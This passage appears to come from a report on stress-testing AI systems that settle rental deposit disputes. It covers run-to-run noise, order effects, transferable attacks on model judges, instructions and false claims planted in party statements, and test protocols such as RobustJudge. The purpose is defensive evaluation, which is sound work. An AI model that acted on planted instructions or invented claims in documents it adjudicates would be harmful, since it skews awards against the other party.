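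Some differences are just noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have produced identical answers, 6.3 per cent of the answers differed, because the way the software grouped requests affected near-ties between words. A service should therefore run some disputes repeatedly without changing anything and set its threshold above the usual variation. Even if only 3 per cent of runs pass the threshold by chance, about 11 per cent of cases run four times will pass it at least once (1 − 0.97⁴).

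The extra runs multiply the cost of the model, but reviewers' time will probably cost more. If order changed outcomes as often as it did for the three large closed models in Suttle and Lillis's tests, 1,000 disputes would produce 110 to 180 reviews from order alone, or 37 to 60 hours at 20 minutes each. The rate may be lower for simple deposit disputes than for the contested appeals in those tests. Reviewers should read the file before they see the awards, because the first figure they see may anchor them.

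Agreement between the four runs is weak evidence that a case is clean, because an invented inspector, a plainly worded instruction or the model's own bias towards orderly statements can affect them all in the same way.

### What a dispute adds to the usual tests

Agent benchmarks let an attacker try repeatedly against the target, while a party to a dispute usually files once and has to practise any attack elsewhere. Such practice can work well. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack on model judges that was developed on an open model, Llama-3-8B, and then succeeded 88 per cent of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 per cent against GPT-4. Both of those target models are now old.

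Bicakci proposes keeping the model and the scoring rubric secret from applicants and having an independent auditor check them. Parties to a dispute need to know the criteria to argue their case, so a service could publish those and keep only its filter settings private. It should then test against two kinds of attacker, one who can query the complete system hundreds of times and one who rehearses on a public model and files once. The first test is closer to the risk from a letting agency that files every week, or from anyone after the settings leak, and the second is closer to the risk from an ordinary tenant.

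The other party can also catch false claims and planted instructions, a safeguard that benchmarks leave out. A landlord can read a tenant's statement and object that no inspector ever came, whereas nobody checks a stranger's email before an AI assistant reads it. Testers could have volunteers play both sides, plant a false claim or an instruction in some statements, and record how often the opponent notices and whether the award then matches the one given without the planted text. Cases in which the respondent never answers need separate results, because nobody checks the claimant's statement.

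Scoring is also harder, because testers can detect skewed awards only by averaging over many runs. They should check that the attacker's valid points still count under the defence, much as He and colleagues require an agent to finish the user's task even when it encounters a prompt injection.

A defence that does well on agent tasks may not transfer to adjudication. RETA, He and colleagues' own method, kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10 per cent by training the model to check that each action follows from the user's request and not from the documents it has read. But an adjudicator is asked only to divide the deposit fairly, and has to get the amount from the documents.

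The closest published protocol is RobustJudge, from Li and colleagues' study of model judges. It tests combinations of attacks and defences, and varies the prompt template and the model. Its standard attacks had limited effect on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging platform, but the comparison of fixed and adaptive tests shows that this result is weak evidence of robustness. A dispute service could adapt the protocol by replacing single texts with pairs of statements and scoring the change in the award.

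When a human arbitrator revises the AI's draft, as happens at the American Arbitration Association, the test should include the arbitrator. Testers could skew some draft awards by 100 or 300 euros and measure how much of the error the arbitrators correct when they have the full file.
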